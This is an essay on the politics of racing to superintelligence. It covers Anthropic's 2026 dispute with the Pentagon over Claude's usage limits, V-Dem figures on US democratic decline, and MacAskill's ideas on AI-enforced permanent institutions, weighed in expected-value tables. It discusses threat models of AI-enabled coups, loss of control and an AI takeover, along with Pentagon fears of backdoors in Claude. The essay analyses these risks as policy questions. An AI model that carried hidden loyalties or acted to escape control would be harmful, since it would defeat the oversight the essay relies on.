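Successful military coups have been extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies, so the risk in the United States probably starts low. But that record covers only situations in which plotters would have needed soldiers.

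### Amodei's ranking and his rule for democracies

Amodei ranks the groups that might use AI to seize power in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He considers how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with, and whether they have a history of repression. His list runs from most to least worrying:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.
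2. Democracies with leading AI, which have legitimate military uses for it but could turn it on their own citizens.
3. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot develop leading models, but they could seize the data centres and run models there.
4. AI companies, which have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. They could still use their products to manipulate the public.

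He therefore worries more about leading democracies than about any autocracy except China. His ranking assumes that China is still competing. If the entente succeeded and China gave up the contest, those democracies would become the greatest danger on his list.

Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which fights disease but can also attack the body. He says democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder to judge, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He wants great caution with these uses, and perhaps direct oversight by Congress or the courts.

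The rule is hard to apply. A government could say a surveillance programme was for catching spies, and voters who never saw the details could not tell whether it made their country more like China.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tested Amodei's limits on his own company. The fullest account of the facts is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

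American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

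On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

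OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

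Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that officials later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. She did not think they would have done either if they had believed the company was a saboteur.

The government did better in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which reviewed a parallel designation under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence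 that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, said the court would probably agree to do so.

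#### Whether the limits held

Anthropic kept its principles, but its limits existed only in a contract and did not bind the Pentagon. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

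The dispute was about what a contract would permit, so it does not show that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans. It is also partly encouraging for democracy, because a company defied the president in public, sued his government, and won in one court while the other case continued. A Chinese company could hardly have done the same. But punishment can discourage others even if a court later finds it illegal. Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's decision would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

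The appeals court's ruling could also make it harder to build AI that refuses illegal orders. Such an AI is compatible in principle with "all lawful uses", but someone has to decide during an operation whether an order is lawful, and a commander could call any AI unreliable if it hesitated.

A Pentagon memo warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, a fear that resembles the secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than other AI models. This concession undermines the case against Anthropic in particular, but it is a reason to audit every model the military buys.

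#### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, since Americans had elected Trump and not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. A Pentagon official later testified that Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, a country where a few executives decided what the military could do would not be very democratic either.

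Canadian Lawyer reports that the Pentagon also considered Anthropic's limits unnecessary, because laws and military policies already covered both uses. Amodei disagrees about surveillance, because he thinks the government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out what most citizens thought of the government. He would support a new law, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

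A law would answer the objection to unelected executives and apply to every AI supplier. But passing one would require a Congress willing to restrain the president.

### How healthy are the democracies in the race?

*Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, David Altman and colleagues (2026), finds that legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in more than a hundred years. The report no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years, though it finds elections largely unaffected so far.

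The data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. V-Dem scored the United States at 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, when it ranked 51st of 179 countries. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly observations since 1789 involve a larger fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

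Democracy is declining in several American allies too. Nord and colleagues list Britain, Italy, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia among the countries that began to "autocratize" in the latest data, meaning that they are becoming substantially less democratic, not that they are already dictatorships. Among other allies, however, Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest democracy scores in the world, and South Korea improved significantly in 2025.

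Other organisations found a much smaller American decline. The figures in this table come from a comparison by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

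The three indices use different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The US score on each fell to its lowest level since at least 2006, but only some of the indices show 2025 as a historic break rather than a bad year.

V-Dem's scores depend mostly on experts' judgement, usually from five or more people for each question. It gives the United States a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025, and even the high estimate is well below the 2024 score. Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether experts have become too pessimistic. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, used more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. V-Dem researchers replied that such signs miss subtler attacks on democracy. The paper predates 2025, so it does not settle what happened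 in the United States that year.

V-Dem updates its election scores only in election years, so the 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 election. V-Dem quotes Staffan Lindberg, who founded its institute, calling the 2026 midterms "a critical test". The opposition Democrats won them in November. Their victory is good evidence that voters can still punish a governing party, though it does not restore the other checks.

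Those other checks matter most for the race, because a president with superintelligence could do a great deal between elections. Even on V-Dem's figures, the United States is far more democratic than China, which has one of the lowest scores in the world. But the US decline happened within a single year and without superintelligence. Anyone who expects an American victory to keep the world free has to explain why the checks would hold once the president had much more power.

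### One project or several companies?

Aschenbrenner would rather entrust superintelligence to a national project than to a chief executive. Public officials already work under laws, courts and congressional committees, whereas a company's founder may answer only to a board.

Secrecy would weaken those controls. Harry Truman had been vice president for almost three months when he became president in April 1945, and only then did he learn the main details of the Manhattan Project. The government would have equally good reasons to hide a superintelligence project from spies. Congress and the courts could not easily restrain a programme they knew little about, and the president would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of.

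The Pentagon dispute suggests one advantage of having several companies. Anthropic could refuse in public and make the government justify itself in court, whereas an employee of a secret national project could resign quietly or risk prison by talking to a journalist. But the Pentagon could also easily turn to another company when Anthropic refused. Anthropic's limits would have held only if the other companies had insisted on them too.

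Having more companies also means having more executives who might misuse their AI. If four companies have similar models, there are four such executives, but each faces three rivals who could notice and resist. That protection disappears if one company pulls far ahead in an intelligence explosion, so having several companies is safer mainly while their models remain similar. The government could help by buying from more than one company and giving outside auditors access to all of them.

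### What say would the allies have?

American voters could at least try to remove a president who abused superintelligence, but people in Britain, Japan or Germany would have no vote, even though their security would depend on how the president used it. Aschenbrenner hopes allies would act as a check, but he also writes in Situational Awareness that the United States "must lead" and use its position to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world.

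His model for the inner alliance, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, is not encouraging. In 1946 Congress, which did not know about the agreement, banned sharing nuclear secrets with foreign governments, including Britain's. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to block American use of the bomb. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

Britain lost its influence once the United States no longer needed its help, and regained some by building its own nuclear weapons. U.S. allies in AI start with more to bargain with than Britain had. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the world's memory chips, and Taiwan makes most of the best processors. These allies could demand a share in control of superintelligence before the coalition wins. If they waited, superintelligence might help the United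 States replace their products.

Allies would need more than a promise of consultation to have a share in control. NATO members have discussed nuclear planning together since the 1960s, but only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Allies could insist on keeping some of the superintelligence project's data centres and complete copies of its models in their own countries. They might also require several governments to approve certain military uses. Each of these measures would slow decisions and create more targets for spies, so a government in a close race would be reluctant to accept them.

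The limits that Anthropic defended also don't protect citizens of allied countries. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but not of Germans or Koreans. A coalition could follow that rule and still let the United States conduct mass surveillance of the other members' citizens.

### Can an unrivalled democracy correct its mistakes?

When people ask why American values should win, Aschenbrenner replies that he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are. He trusts "error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption" more than any particular plan for humanity. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its mistakes permanent, whereas voters in a democracy can remove the people responsible and try something else.

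This is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner to the Chinese Communist Party. It is a weaker reason to want any winner to have no rivals, because competition between countries also helps them correct their errors. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider how racial segregation helped Communist propaganda abroad. The court ruled against segregated schools two years later. Activists had fought segregation for decades, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the government another reason to listen to them.

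Foreign rivals can also make a democracy less free. During the Cold War, thousands of Americans lost their jobs because of fear of communism, and the FBI spied on civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King. A country that no longer feared China might find it easier to give up emergency powers and secret programmes. Losing a rival could therefore help or harm American freedom, depending on how well domestic checks on power were working.

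Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition and impose a grand plan, and he hopes Americans will rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers. But the framers expected ambitious people to abuse power, so they divided it between Congress, the president, the courts and the states. Applying their approach to superintelligence would mean dividing control of the AI before anyone wins, while the president still needs other people's cooperation.

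Rapid AI progress makes mistakes harder to correct. At the rate of military progress Aschenbrenner expects, one four-year presidential term could contain more than forty years' worth. Courts are slow. Six months passed between Trump's order against Anthropic and Lin's ruling, and at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the tasks AI can complete become about three times as long in that time. A democracy therefore has a reason to want slower progress even if its researchers are confident that they can control the AI, because judges and voters would have a better chance to act before a mistake became hard to undo.

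## Could a free order last indefinitely, and how does that compare with the alternative?

No government has yet made its institutions permanent. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and foreign armies sometimes intervene. Some researchers think AI could remove each of these causes of change. If they are right, both Amodei's "eternal 1991" and an eternal dictatorship are technically possible.

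### How AI could make an order permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error. Institutions built from AGI could then, they argue, pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about what technology would allow, not whether anyone would choose to do it.

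In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a country or coalition that dominates the world after AGI arrives could make its constitution last forever. It could train an AGI to enforce the constitution, then build every police robot and weapon to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally restart the original to check whether newer versions had drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

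The copies protect against accidents. If each of ten copies had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten in that year would be 10⁻²⁰. A war or a flaw shared by all the copies would make the real risk much higher.

Restarting the original would prevent the slow reinterpretation that changes human constitutions. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed segregated railway carriages, and in 1954 it held that the amendment forbade segregated schools. An AGI built to preserve the court's 1896 reading would have kept the schools segregated.

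Robot soldiers and police could enforce an authoritarian order, but MacAskill thinks rulers might eventually have little need for force. Most future minds will probably be AI systems with preferences that someone designed, and parents or governments may also learn to choose children's values. Subjects designed to admire their ruler would not need watching. He also imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would not face a succession crisis or a palace coup.

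The remaining threat is foreign rivals, which a single dominant power would not have. Rivals could also coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack, because each could then keep whatever it held when the balance settled. New inventions have always upset such balances, but MacAskill expects this to stop once people have discovered nearly every possible technology. Two countries could also bind each other permanently with a treaty enforced by AI in both countries, provided each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed it.

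Almost every political order has eventually changed, which seems to count against the idea that one could last indefinitely. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it is not evidence that political change is slowing now. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

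The mechanism also depends on solving the control problem. An AI guardian would have to keep the same goals through every upgrade for centuries, with nobody able to overrule it. Developers in 2026 could not demonstrate that kind of reliability for models already in use. Anyone who doubts that two years is enough to make superintelligence safe should also doubt that the winner could quickly build a trustworthy permanent guardian. The winner might take longer, with superintelligent help, but would have to stay in power and stay free until the guardian was ready.

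### What "indefinitely" demands

Suppose a political order has the same risk *r* of collapsing every year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Risk of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a free order to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its risk of collapse must be below 0.007 per cent a year, or less than one collapse in about 14,000 years. By its own traditional dating, the Republic of Venice lasted eleven centuries, until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. An order with an even chance of lasting as long as Venice would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 years. Venice also shows that an order can survive while becoming less free. From 1297 it restricted its Great Council to a largely closed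 group of families, and the republic continued for five more centuries with most Venetians shut out of power.

If rulers can use their time in power to make themselves safer, it is wrong to assume a constant risk of their losing power. MacAskill calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

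Suppose their chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on. The chance that they never lose power is then about 81 per cent. If the chance of losing power instead stayed at 10 per cent in each period, they would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but no chance of lasting for ever. They can therefore last for ever only if the risk keeps falling quickly enough.

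MacAskill applies the idea to a scenario close to Amodei's hope. The American founders wrote liberal values into the constitution, and those values have survived in modified form for over two centuries. He suggests that if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders might have shaped the very distant future. This assumes that the United States would still hold those values when it built the institutions.

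Whether China or the United States became dominant could also matter forever, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition. This is partly why MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He guesses that what happens this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

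This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it gives less guidance. Hundreds of millions of people still speak languages descended from Latin, long after the Roman Empire fell, but no emperor could have foreseen how they would live or what they would believe. To justify racing for the sake of the distant future, an advocate has to show that a democratic victory would make that future better, not just different.

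### Can a free order be made permanent and stay free?

A government can entrench outcomes, such as a state religion or one-party rule, or only the rules that let people change outcomes, such as regular elections, free speech and independent courts. Someone who wants freedom to last has to entrench only the rules, since a people that could never change its laws would not be governing itself.

The American constitution set out a procedure for amendments, but until 1808 it forbade any amendment to a clause that protected the import of enslaved people. If an AI had enforced that exception permanently, it would have preserved one of the worst features of the original constitution.

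MacAskill wants to protect the process by which society works out its future. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he compared this to the American constitutional convention, which established a way to deliberate and experiment without settling every result. He calls the condition he hopes for "viatopia", which Forethought describes as a waystation from which society could reach a very good future. People can see the value of viatopia without knowing what that future is, just as a teenager can see the use of a good education without knowing what career to choose.

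Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the process. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes an earlier statement of MacAskill's view that, if lock-in is inevitable, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The post criticises him as politically obtuse for paying too little attention to individual conscience and the views of people alive now. A devout citizen might not want to live forever under rules designed to encourage moral exploration, and would have no later chance to vote against them.

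#### When voters choose to abolish elections

Suppose that after a free campaign, 60 per cent of voters choose to end elections and give one leader permanent power. If the AI guardian accepts the result, the free order was not permanent. If it refuses, the majority cannot have the government it voted for.

There is a good democratic argument for refusing. The vote would bind the 40 per cent who opposed it and everyone too young to take part, and it would stop the same voters from changing their minds in ten years. A guardian that blocked only this kind of decision would take away one choice to protect all the later ones.

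West Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The rule was a response to March 1933, when the German parliament, with its Communist members in jail or in hiding, voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. The rule lasts only as long as enough German courts and officials are willing to enforce it.

Guardians meant to protect democracy can also destroy it. In January 1992 the Algerian army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was about to win, partly on the grounds that the party would end democracy. The civil war that followed killed tens of thousands of people, and Algeria did not become a democracy. An AI able to overrule any majority would be more powerful than the Algerian army, and citizens could not remove it if it judged badly.

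Many cases would be less clear than a vote to abolish elections. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because of the Second World War, and a strict guardian might have treated the delay as a coup. Digital minds could raise a harder problem. If they could vote, a rich person might create a million of them overnight to win an election, but permanently excluding them might deny the vote to beings who deserved it. The guardian would end up governing, because it would have to settle such questions itself.

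Elections could continue but become meaningless, because a party that could choose the next generation's political opinions would win every time, even if the votes were counted honestly.

#### Weaker guarantees

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes the more modest suggestion that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights, which he thinks would make constitutions "more self-enforcing". A monitor that reports to judges and voters could make a free country last longer, but it could not make freedom permanent, because people would still make the final decision and could ignore it.

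Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill similarly proposes that major laws and institutions created around the time of AGI should lapse unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, which they replaced nine years later, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

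Expiry dates stop an early mistake from becoming permanent, but they also give opponents of a free order a regular chance to end it. If its basic institutions came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95 per cent chance of passing each time, they would have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. A free order can reduce this danger by making its central rules harder to change, but this also makes bad rules harder to correct.

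### Why tyranny may be easier to lock in

Unlike a democratic government, a dictator who wants to rule forever does not have to give opponents a chance to win. AI may widen this difference. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI advice on strategy "structurally tend to favor autocracies".

The asymmetry matters most over long periods. In an invented example, a single free political order covers the world and has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. If a dictatorship can never end, the world will almost certainly have become one within a thousand years. A lower yearly risk only delays this.

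Now suppose that a dictatorship also has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming free again. In the long run, the world is free about half the time. If the chance of recovery is 2 per cent, it is free two-thirds of the time. In both cases, people would have prevented permanent tyranny without making freedom permanent. Preventing an inescapable tyranny is therefore the better-supported aim. It does not require a guardian that can protect elections for 10,000 years, and it lets later generations recover from their ancestors' failures.

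The asymmetry is a tendency and could be smaller than it looks. A dictator needs reliable AI as much as a democracy does, and one who has replaced every general and official with AI has fewer people who would notice if it developed its own aims. A free country could also use AI to protect its courts and expose plots. Much of the difference may therefore lie in what rulers want, since autocrats usually try to entrench themselves, while committed democrats accept that they may lose the next election.

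#### What this means for the race

The risk of permanent tyranny gives democracies a reason to stay ahead of China. MacAskill lists faster AI development in democracies, better security and export controls among the possible ways to stop an autocracy from dominating the world. But he also wants to stop any single country from dominating, even a democracy, because a democracy might later become autocratic. He suggests developing AGI through a project shared by several countries, or giving American allies a larger role in making chips.

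*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might gradually become a world government without anyone planning it. It would therefore be better for governments to lead the project than for a private company to do so, and better for a coalition of democracies to run it than a single country. The coalition would also make its arrangements explicitly temporary. This proposal resembles Amodei's entente, except that an "eternal" result would mean the design had failed.

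Avoiding a takeover would not necessarily keep the future open. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up different processes, since either competition or a seizure of power might stop values from changing. For example, a country whose AI workforce never rested might outgrow countries that reserved resources for human leisure, until few of those countries were left. A balance of power might do little to prevent this, even though nobody would have chosen it.

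### Weighing tyranny against loss of control

Racing may reduce the risk of permanent tyranny but increase the risk of losing control of AI. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how bad authoritarian rule would be. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

In this example, a free future has a value of 1, loss of control has a value of 0 and worldwide authoritarian rule has a value of *v*. Without a race, the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, and the risk of authoritarian rule if people keep control is 40 per cent. Racing raises the first risk to 20 per cent and cuts the second to 10 per cent.

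| Outcome | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (value 0) | 10% | 20% |
| Authoritarian rule (value *v*) | 0.9 × 40% = 36% | 0.8 × 10% = 8% |
| Free future (value 1) | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.8 × 90% = 72% |
| Expected value | 0.54 + 0.36*v* | 0.72 + 0.08*v* |

Racing is better when 0.72 + 0.08*v* exceeds 0.54 + 0.36*v*, which happens when *v* is below about 0.64. Someone who thought an authoritarian future was 30 per cent as good as a free one would therefore favour racing, by 0.74 to 0.65, while someone who put it at 90 per cent would oppose racing, by 0.86 to 0.79.

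The threshold moves a great deal when the risks change.

| Risk of losing control, without and with a race | Risk of authoritarian rule if people keep control, without and with a race | Racing is better when *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 40% and 10% | 0.82 |
| 10% and 20% | 40% and 10% | 0.64 |
| 10% and 20% | 40% and 25% | 0.38 |
| 10% and 30% | 40% and 10% | 0.31 |
| 10% and 20% | 20% and 10% | 0 |

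The row with 25 per cent could describe a race that makes Chinese domination much less likely but an American dictatorship more likely. In the last row, racing makes sense only if authoritarian rule would be worse than losing control of AI. People with the same political values could therefore disagree about racing because they estimate these risks differently.

#### What would make authoritarian rule better or worse

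Disagreements about *v* begin with what the regime would do. A rich, orderly one-party state that left most people's private lives alone would be much better than a world run by a sadist. MacAskill thinks potential world dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and he takes seriously the possibility that one would torture enemies for entertainment. If the result were worse than losing control, *v* would be negative. At *v* = −1, racing still comes out ahead in the original example, by 0.64 to 0.18.

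He also argues that any dictatorship would lose the benefits of bargaining between people with different moral views. If some people wanted to preserve wild planets and others wanted to build cities, a free society with enough space could give both groups most of what they wanted, while a dictator could impose one group's preference on everyone.

Another disagreement is over whether most possible futures are either wonderful or nearly worthless. If they were, *v* would probably be close to 0 or 1. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against this view in *Beyond existential risk* and find it implicit in Bostrom's principle of concentrating on existential risk. If they are right, a value such as 0.3 or 0.7 becomes more plausible, and whether democracies should race could depend on which of the two is closer to the truth.

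The value someone gives *v* also depends on which people they count and over what period. Loss of control might kill everyone now alive, while most people would survive under a dictatorship and might live longer than they do today. Someone who cared mainly about the present generation would probably set *v* fairly high. Someone who gave most weight to the enormous number of people who might live later would care more about whether the dictatorship lasted.

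That person might also question the value of 0 for loss of control. MacAskill points out that if AI displaced humanity, a civilisation of AI systems would probably continue. People who consider this a long-term disaster judge that civilisation to be worse than a human one, and they may well be right. But if the AI civilisation were worth 0.2, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.64 to 0.71, making the race slightly easier to justify.

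The example also assumes authoritarian rule over the whole world. If the Communist Party ruled only China, about five-sixths of the world's people would live elsewhere. If everyone counts equally and life under the regime is valued at 0.2, the world as a whole would be worth about 0.86. At that value, a race that raised the risk of losing control of AI to 20 per cent would not be worthwhile. The argument for accepting such a risk is much stronger if China would otherwise dominate everyone.

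#### Would an authoritarian regime stay as it is?

Authoritarian governments sometimes produce their own reformers. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state and preserve his system. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped dismantle it, and Spain held free elections within two years. Taiwan's ruling party ended martial law in 1987 and allowed a direct presidential election in 1996.

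The chance of such a change raises *v*. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be worth 0.2, while one that soon became free would be worth almost as much as a free future. A 50 per cent chance of reform makes *v* about 0.6, so racing is still slightly better in the original example. Racing is worse if the chance of reform is above about 55 per cent.

AI might make those odds lower than history suggests. Unlike Franco, a dictator with advanced AI might be able to live forever and choose his successor's real opinions. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could later give up power or think carefully about what is right, but he considers such reflection less likely under a dictatorship because the ruler would never have to answer critics or even hear from them. A ruling party might be more open to change than one immortal person, since its members could still disagree and compete for the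 leadership.

The same question applies to the winner of the race. Suppose half of the free futures in the original example soon became permanent dictatorships, with or without a race. The threshold would fall from 0.64 to about 0.47, because racing would do less to secure lasting freedom while adding the same risk of losing control.

An agreement is another alternative to racing, besides doing nothing. Suppose it cut the risk of losing control to 5 per cent and left a 30 per cent risk of authoritarian rule if people kept control. Its expected value would be 0.665 + 0.285*v*, which is higher than the race's whenever *v* is above about 0.27. Someone who put *v* at 0.4 would prefer the agreement to the race, and the race to doing nothing.
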